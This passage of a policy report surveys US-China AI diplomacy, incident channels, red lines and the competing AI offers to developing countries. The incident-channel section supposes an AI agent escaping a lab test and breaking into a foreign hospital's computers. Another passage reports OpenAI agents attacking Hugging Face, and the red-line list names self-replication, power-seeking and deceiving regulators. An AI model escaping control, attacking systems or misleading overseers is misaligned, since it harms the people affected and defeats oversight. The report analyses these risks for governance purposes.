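Some of the missing techniques could come from joint research, but safety research can also help a rival. A method that makes a system more reliable makes it more useful to an army, and a test for dangerous capabilities may teach others how to bring them out. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information held by the British and American AI safety institutes by these risks:

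| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share by default |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI incidents | Early safety research | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Standards for tests and risk management | Detailed test methods | Test results before a model's release |
| Software for running tests | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Access to unreleased models |
| Lessons on running an institute | Test results after release | Weights, private data and training secrets |

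Thurnherr wrote about a network of institutes led by the United States, so the scheme needs to be stricter for sharing between the United States and China. Most of the first column would probably stay where it is. Shared definitions of an incident would not give either country a better model, and the two governments need them for their planned incident channel. Much of the middle column would probably move to the right, because an American institute that worries about leaks from an ally will worry more about sharing the same material with China. The scheme is also tentative, and its ratings are based on Thurnherr's judgement rather than on observed leaks.

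Verification equipment is another good candidate for joint work, since neither government would trust a device the other had built alone. Engineers from both countries could design and attack a prototype using ordinary chips that contain no secrets. They would learn something about each other's methods, but much less than they would from inspecting a working laboratory.

Data filtering shows how researchers can share a safeguard without sharing the danger. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published their models and filtering code, which any developer can use. If Chinese companies adopted the method for their open-weight models, Americans would be safer too. Maiwald and colleagues published their finding that the safeguard fails, so that others would not rely on it, but withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the code for reversing it. Thurnherr's caution that some duplication is useful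 applies to any such exchange, because institutes that all rely on the same research may also share its mistakes.

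## What rival states have agreed and refused since 2023: the diplomatic record

American and Chinese engineers could design an inspection device together only if their governments allowed it. Since 2023 the two governments have endorsed several of the same texts on AI, but only two of their understandings, both on military AI, limit what either may do.

### Declarations and resolutions

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not specify any capabilities that models must never have.

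A smaller group at the same summit, which did not include China, backed safety tests of new models before release. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, again without China. Beijing had accepted a general description of the danger but joined neither of these more specific texts. China's absence may not have been entirely its own choice, since the testing group consisted mostly of American allies.

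The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, which was easy because neither resolution was binding, covered military AI or specified a sum of money. Together, they covered safety and help for developing countries, the two halves of the proposed bargain, but neither made a country's access to training or computing power depend on its safety rules.

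Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a more definite agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement also included no way to verify compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until the two countries' leaders met in May 2026.

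The clearest refusals came at the Paris summit in February 2025, where about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China and most EU members signed, so a country's political system was a poor guide to whether it would sign.

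A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that offered voluntary ways to widen access to AI. At the same summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. His rejection is compatible with the American endorsement because the declaration created no obligations.

The United States has also resisted the UN's newest bodies. The General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published its first report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, told Kawamori that it was the UN's first platform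 for discussing AI governance. Companies, academics and civil society took part alongside governments. Neither the panel, which assesses evidence, nor the Dialogue, which discusses it, can impose limits on states.

| Text or understanding | Who joined | Limit on dangers | Promise of benefits | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including both rivals | None; names the risks | General support for development | None |
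| American-led UN resolution, 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | Calls for safe civilian AI | Encourages help for developing countries | None |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote | None | Capacity building, no sum | None |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | United States and China | Human control of nuclear weapons use | None | Political promise |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; not the US or UK | None | Narrower digital divides, no fixed duty | None |
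| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including both rivals | None | Voluntary sharing of AI resources | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025–2026 | General Assembly; the US opposed the panel's appointment | None | Discussion of the AI divide | None |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | United States and China | None; an incident channel | Talks on benefits | Political promise |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | Humans involved in major military action | None | No published text |

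None of these texts makes benefits conditional on accepting limits. Many governments have endorsed safety and sharing as separate aims, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept limits in exchange for benefits.

### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their May summit in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a specific aim, a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Relations were poor at the time. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and China had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent company. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Beijing's Tsinghua University, told AFP (published by TAG24) that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

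Little happened in public over the summer. In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), but did not say what that consensus required.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions this in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. China's commerce ministry later called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent then told an American broadcaster that the two sides had agreed on an incident line and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Including AI safety in the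 trade consultations gives it a place in talks that both governments already value, but it also exposes AI safety to disputes over tariffs and puts trade and finance officials in charge of a subject that also needs engineers.

The presidents confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. Their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel between them for AI incidents. CBS News reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both the channel and the memorandum were meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict.

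On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had changed its position. Sputnik China's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the journalist contrasted China's support for broad, multilateral cooperation with the American preference for a narrow safety arrangement and warnings between particular parties. The new channel looked closer to the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but repeated that the UN should be the main forum and said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States. China had apparently accepted a narrow arrangement with the United States without giving up its broader demands elsewhere.

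Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. An exchange on testing would go beyond an emergency line, because it could influence what companies do before an accident. But neither country requires developers to test every advanced model for mass harm, so officials would partly be comparing voluntary practices.

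Relations were less friendly in the last days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the United States announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. Asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

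Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Global Times reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, which is weaker than September's agreement to establish one. The newspaper may have been cautious, but its report doesn't indicate that the presidents settled how the channel would work.

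### Where the two accounts differ

The governments' own statements agree most closely on the procedures they announced in September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* sets the two September texts side by side, and later statements by officials add the other differences:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders accepted | "Artificial intelligence" |
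| Dialogue | Risks and benefits; next meeting by November | Risks and benefits; next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Absent from the reported summit statements |
| Military AI | Bessent says humans must take part in major operations | Xi wants AI under human control, with no specific reference to armies |
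| Common rules | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks |

Trump announced the guardrails at a press briefing on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi's call for coordination is compatible with such a plan but is not a commitment to common rules.

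The military understanding is harder to interpret because Bessent described it in more than one way. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. Under the second version, an army could still automate most of what happens after an operation begins. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but break the first.

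VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in a written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

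### The missing November round

The two governments had promised another AI dialogue in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that they had set it for the 27th and that officials were arranging the agenda and participants within the trade consultations. No known public record confirms that the meeting took place or shows what it produced.

The trade talks make this silence more noticeable. Officials from the two countries held the first meeting of a new farm trade group in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, although the group had reached no specific agreement. An AI meeting could have taken place in secret, since both sides would have more to hide than in farm trade talks. They may also have postponed it, or decided that the presidents'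 conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The promised incident channel still had no published operating rules.

### How an incident channel would work

A channel needs agreed rules as well as a telephone line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the September announcement left open which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Californian company on a Saturday night and entered the computers of a hospital in Guangzhou, without anyone in either government having ordered it, officials would have to decide whether the incident qualified and what to tell each other.

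The American government has to learn of the escape before it can warn China. Current American rules might not require the company to report it, and China's incident guide might not cover a similar escape in China. Without better domestic reporting, either government might learn of an accident only when the victim uses the channel to accuse it, too late to send a warning.

Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Guangzhou break-in would meet that test as soon as it happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.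 Under that threshold, the Americans could wait to report such an attack until the hospital's systems failed.

If agents broke into foreign computers 300 times a year and three of the break-ins were dangerous, the lower threshold would produce nearly six warnings a week, 99% of them about minor events, and staff might stop taking them seriously. The higher threshold would produce three warnings a year, but some would arrive after the damage had begun.

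Someone must also be able to act on the warning. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the countries' existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They could identify the agent's traffic and help the hospital block it, which a diplomat probably could not do. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both presidents should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. Staff would therefore need authority to pass a warning up without waiting for several ministries to approve it.

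The hardest part is deciding what the message should contain. A useful warning would give the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used and a way to stop it. To show that nobody had ordered an attack, the Americans might also have to disclose the agent's instructions and activity records. Those could reveal how the model works, which flaws it found and how the company tests it. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. As a compromise, the Americans could send the facts needed for defence immediately and let a small group of technical staff examine selected records later.

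Even then, neither government could prove its claims through the channel. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that an accident is not a deliberate attack. The hospital could check whether the American information matched its own records, but a government that had ordered the attack could send accurate information too. A prompt warning would still help the hospital limit the damage, and would make an innocent explanation somewhat more believable than if it came only after China had complained.

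### Red lines and risk levels

Scientists have gone further than governments in defining dangerous capabilities. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western researchers together outside official channels since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, who later became a co-chair of the UN panel, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five *red lines*, meaning things no AI system should do:

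- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- help someone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The meetings produced a common list and kept researchers in contact while official relations were bad. At a later meeting in Venice, researchers discussed emergency preparedness and verification. Scientists can discuss such ideas without committing their governments, which makes agreement easier but less valuable. Neither Washington nor Beijing has turned the list into binding rules. OpenAI's agents arguably came close to the fourth line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but there was no automatic international response because no government had committed to one.

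The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed replacing fixed red lines with graded risk levels, which could tie the response to the severity of the problem. In a hypothetical scheme, governments would mention a contained laboratory failure in a quarterly exchange, report an agent within 24 hours if it had reached foreign computers, and telephone immediately if it threatened a power grid. Only the highest level would require a company to shut the system down.

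Grades suit an incident channel because most incidents are neither trivial nor catastrophic. Officials could also revise the levels as models improve without admitting that they had moved a red line. However, a government could avoid an embarrassing duty by grading its own accident one level too low. Red lines can also be disputed, but they make it harder to claim that a system that helped make a biological weapon was only a moderate problem. The two governments could combine the approaches, using grades for accidents and fixed prohibitions for a few capabilities that both consider unacceptable.

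### What both governments refuse

In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others. He put the lead over China at a year or more but gave no evidence. His remarks rule out two parts of many treaty proposals, a joint slowdown and the transfer of frontier technology to the rival. They do not rule out warnings about accidents, which require the leading country to give up much less.

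The guardrails he announced in November need not contradict this, since a government can restrict certain uses of AI without slowing its development. But they fit poorly with the hostility to "globalist regulation" he expressed the day before. Bessent has also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials consider the lead a safety measure, they will see any limit that narrows it as dangerous.

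China has not offered to slow down either. Its officials call for AI to stay under human control, but they regularly pair governance with development. After the May summit, for example, Guo urged the two countries to promote both. A joint freeze would keep China behind, much as Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb, so China has its own reason to prefer safety measures that let it keep catching up.

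Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September summit may have produced nearly all that current relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. According to The Straits Times, Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If both are right, a narrower gap could make the talks harder to sustain just as the number of powerful systems outside American control grows.

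Some American politicians want to slow down. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November about the risk of losing control over superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, but her demand is not party policy. A pause that bound only American companies would also give China a chance to catch up, which Trump says he wants to prevent.

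## Competing offers of AI access and training to other countries

While the United States and China discuss incidents, both are also offering AI to other countries. China offers free models, training and a seat in a new international organisation. The United States offers to sell complete AI systems, and it has formed a group of partners to protect the supply of chips and other inputs. These offers are the closest either government has come to large-scale benefit sharing, although both also serve commercial and diplomatic aims.

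### China's models and training places

China set out its position in a non-binding plan in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), the plan's aims include helping developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".

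Open-weight models are the part of the offer that people already use. Chatham House cites a newspaper's count of nearly one billion downloads for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The download count is a poor measure of benefit, because one developer may download the same model many times and the total does not show how many came from poor countries.

A free model still needs expensive computers to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip typically holds 80 gigabytes, so a university would need at least 18 of them just to load the model. Many users would have to choose a smaller model or rent access from a company, and renting would make them dependent on a supplier again.

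Companies may also stop releasing new open models. Chatham House cites a report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that companies may run short of money because they cannot charge a lasting premium for weights that anyone can use. If releases stopped, countries would keep the copies they had, but those would become outdated.

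In July 2026 President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. China will also set up AI application centres with members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the African Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mainly Asian security and economic bloc.

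China's promise amounts to 1,000 training places a year. If the 37 other founding members of its new organisation shared them equally, each would get about 27. That could make a difference to a small ministry in Lesotho, but hardly to Indonesia. The total may also include training that China already provides. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly gathers together what China already does with individual countries.

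### WAICO and its founding agreement

The new body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

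| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
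| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so at least two more countries had to ratify it before WAICO could legally begin work.

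The text of the WAICO agreement was not public at first, and Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, complained about this. By late August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, could analyse it article by article. He reports that WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Any state can apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria for admission, and the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, approves applications. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

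WAICO's Council can meet when two-thirds of the members attend. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision, fewer than half the membership. With only three members, two could meet, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then amount to a bilateral arrangement. China's influence would come from hosting the secretariat and supplying much of the technology; he describes no veto or extra votes for it.

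WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council can also take their wealth into account. It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort WAICO's purposes, and the organisation may earn income from its projects. The Council still has to settle the details, so governments signed without knowing what they would pay or how much help they would get.

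The agreement barely covers dangerous capabilities. Its aims include addressing AI's risks together and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, and WAICO is supposed to align its members' rules and technical standards. But Magliveras mentions no requirement that members test models, report incidents or keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The agreement also encourages members to build open-source systems together, and these would be harder to control later if they became dangerous.

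Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. Rules for the most advanced models would mainly affect China, since few other members could build such models soon. The members with the most to gain from Chinese technology would have to be willing to put pressure on China, their main supplier.

### American exports and Pax Silica

The American offer is mostly a sales programme. Under Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, investment and technical advice. A buyer gets a working system with official backing but has to pay for it. Every package must comply with American export controls.

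The order also aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States added a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, whose volunteers are meant to help partner countries use American AI. This comes closer to capacity building, although it is also designed to spread American products.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that cooperate on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tseng, writing in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to China's government, quotes the declaration and the State Department's statement on it.

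The signatories promise to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together. Sensitive technology includes the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains need, and critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks and the energy systems they run on. The signatories define technology as sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The declaration does not name China. It calls for cooperation in enforcing each signatory's protective rules.

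The State Department proposes five working groups, covering pro-innovation policies, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience. The adoption group might benefit hospitals or schools, but the Pax Silica declaration mainly protects technology and infrastructure that members already have. India is the only signatory without a high-income economy. Pax Silica therefore offers little to a country like Zambia unless the United States and its partners want that country's minerals.

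### Controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them since 2022, although it relaxed some of the restrictions in 2025. The controls are meant to slow China's AI development, but they also affect countries that want to host data centres. On the day of the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department published a rule to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from using advanced American chips in third countries, according to Tseng.

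A Malaysian company that fills a data centre with American chips and rents half of them to Chinese customers may now have to turn those customers away, even if they only want to read medical scans. The same rule would allow a customer from a country it doesn't cover to rent the chips for much riskier work. The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, which is easier to check than what a model can do but is a much weaker indicator of danger.

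Washington has also cut off access to finished models. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* reports that the order applied to all non-Americans. The ban was short, and fear of a powerful hacking tool may have justified it, but it affected allies as well as rivals. Foreign users, such as a hospital in Tokyo, could not have kept their access by promising to follow safety rules.

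Under conditional access, a recipient would lose a service only for breaking a rule. In June, foreign users lost a service because of their nationality and got it back when the American government reversed its decision. Blablová says such confusing and rapidly changing policies could make China look like the more predictable partner. China may lose that advantage if it adopts its own restrictions on downloads.

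### Offers through the United Nations and New Delhi

Many governments would rather not depend on either power. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked in New Delhi for a Global Fund on AI to build basic skills, data and computing capacity in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is about three times the current three-year budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Rich countries contribute to that fund under an agreed schedule, but the AI fund would depend on voluntary donations.

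The New Delhi summit also produced several voluntary programmes. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI encourages wider access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons helps countries copy successful uses of AI, and the Trusted AI Commons collects tools and tests for making systems safer. Using these tests may well make a country more careful, but none of the programmes makes benefits conditional on passing them.

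Regional groups make similar promises. In September 2025, leaders of nine Shanghai Cooperation Organization members promised to cooperate on AI infrastructure, training and investment. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces their declaration, under which providing resources for members' investment projects is voluntary. The declaration calls for safe and responsible AI but does not specify which capabilities members should restrict.

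### What recipients must accept

The main offers compare as follows:

| Offer | What recipients get | What they must accept | Required limits on their own dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Files they can keep and adapt | The developer's licence; their own computing costs | None |
| WAICO and Chinese training | Courses, contacts and joint projects | Annual contributions, for WAICO members | None reported |
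| American exports programme | Chips, models and applications, with possible loans | The price; American export controls | None as a general condition of purchase |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and AI adoption | Protection of shared technology from "hostile actors" | None reported |
| UN fund and New Delhi programmes | Proposed funding; shared tools and examples | Little so far | None |

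None of these offers requires the recipient country to limit what its own AI systems may do. The American conditions come closest, since keeping chips and models from certain users can also keep dangerous capabilities from them. But a recipient could follow every export rule and still let a local company build a model that helps people make pathogens.

Competition between the two powers may make such a condition harder to introduce. If Washington required incident reports and inspections before it supplied a general-purpose model, a government that objected could download a Chinese model instead. China would face the same problem if it imposed conditions first and an American company offered similar weights. A common minimum standard would prevent recipients from using one supplier's offer to avoid or weaken the other's conditions, so safety conditions probably depend on some agreement between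 the suppliers.

Recipients may not want such conditions either. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, the former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries must first be able to take part in the AI economy. This is a reasonable objection to a heavy licensing system for farming software, but a weaker one to a ban on help with biological weapons, which would place very little burden on Mongolia's AI industry.

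### India and other countries with several partners

India has had dealings with almost all of these schemes. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the same month it hosted the New Delhi summit. Four months later the American order cut off Indians and other foreigners from the two Anthropic models. In July China announced its application centres for BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, both of which include India. India did not join WAICO, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

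India's choices are consistent with wanting American chips and investment while keeping other options open. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization but was not among the nine countries named in the organisation's AI declaration. It has not fully accepted the American view either. The Indian Express warned that legitimate concern about safety could become a "cloak for technology denial", and gave the June order as an example. It compared this to earlier uses of environmental and child labour standards to restrict trade. The argument is the newspaper's, not the government's, but it shows how safety conditions can look to people who have lost access.

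India's case also shows that membership is a poor guide to benefits. India can use any open-weight model without joining WAICO, and its place in Pax Silica did not protect its users in June. Judging whether the American partnership was worth more to India than the Chinese offer would require figures for the chips, loans and trained engineers each had brought, which the governments' announcements do not provide.

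Other countries also keep several partners. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, but they could also take part in the planned Chinese centres, the former as a member of BRICS and the latter as a member of ASEAN. Serbia and Georgia signed the WAICO agreement while they were candidates for European Union membership, which would require them to apply the AI Act. None of the ten San Francisco signatories is on SESEC's list of WAICO members, but these ties make the division between the camps less strict than the two lists suggest.

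Many WAICO members see the organization as a way to gain influence as well as technology. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Both were guests at China's event, and a Chinese state agency selected the remarks, but developing countries have made similar arguments for a say at the United Nations.

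### What each side says about the other's motives

Xi told the conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably criticizing mainly American chip controls. The complaint has some merit, because the November rule covers harmless as well as dangerous work. But China also wants to restrict exports of some of its own AI technology on security grounds.

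Critics of WAICO say China is using development aid to spread its own way of governing. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO will help normalise state control of information. He says such institutions have influence through training courses, technical standards and lasting networks, as well as through their stated principles. Blablová thinks China's principles might spread mainly through its models and infrastructure, which countries choose for their low price.

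Supporters reply that American companies create dependence too. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), a strongly sympathetic opinion article, presents the ideas of Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University. Shen wants countries to build infrastructure, skills and data together instead of buying access to a closed platform that locks them in. By this standard, open weights are better than a subscription, but a Chinese data centre that only Chinese engineers could maintain would be no better than an American one.

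An offer can be useful whatever the supplier's motives. A country can learn valuable skills on a course that China runs for influence, and American loans can pay for a good hospital system even if they are meant to beat a Chinese bidder. Motives matter more when a recipient disagrees with its supplier, because the supplier may then be tempted to withdraw the benefit. Contracts that set out the grounds for suspension and allowed an appeal would protect recipients better, as in the hypothetical case of State N.

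### How much has reached recipients

There is far more evidence of promises than of results. WAICO gained 38 founding members within four months, but in November Guo described practical cooperation and capacity building as work still to be done. The 5,000 training places are a five-year target. On the American side, the Export-Import Bank's nearly $8 million in support for AI exports predates the current programme.

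Better measures would count what changes for recipients. For training, governments could publish how many people finished a course and how many were using the skills in their own country two years later. Teaching ten engineers to run a hospital's AI system might do more for patients than a week of seminars for 100 officials, even if the seminars would look better in an announcement. For computing, the useful figures would be the hours that local developers actually received and the price they paid.

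Even good figures would not show how much an offer helped unless they were compared with what would have happened without it. A clinic that starts using a Chinese model might otherwise have used an American one, or a free model from somewhere else, and its patients might have been just as well off. Researchers could compare clinics that receive support early with similar clinics that have to wait. Until governments publish such data, nobody can say which power's offer has done more good, or whether the benefits are valuable enough that a recipient would accept safety limits to keep them.
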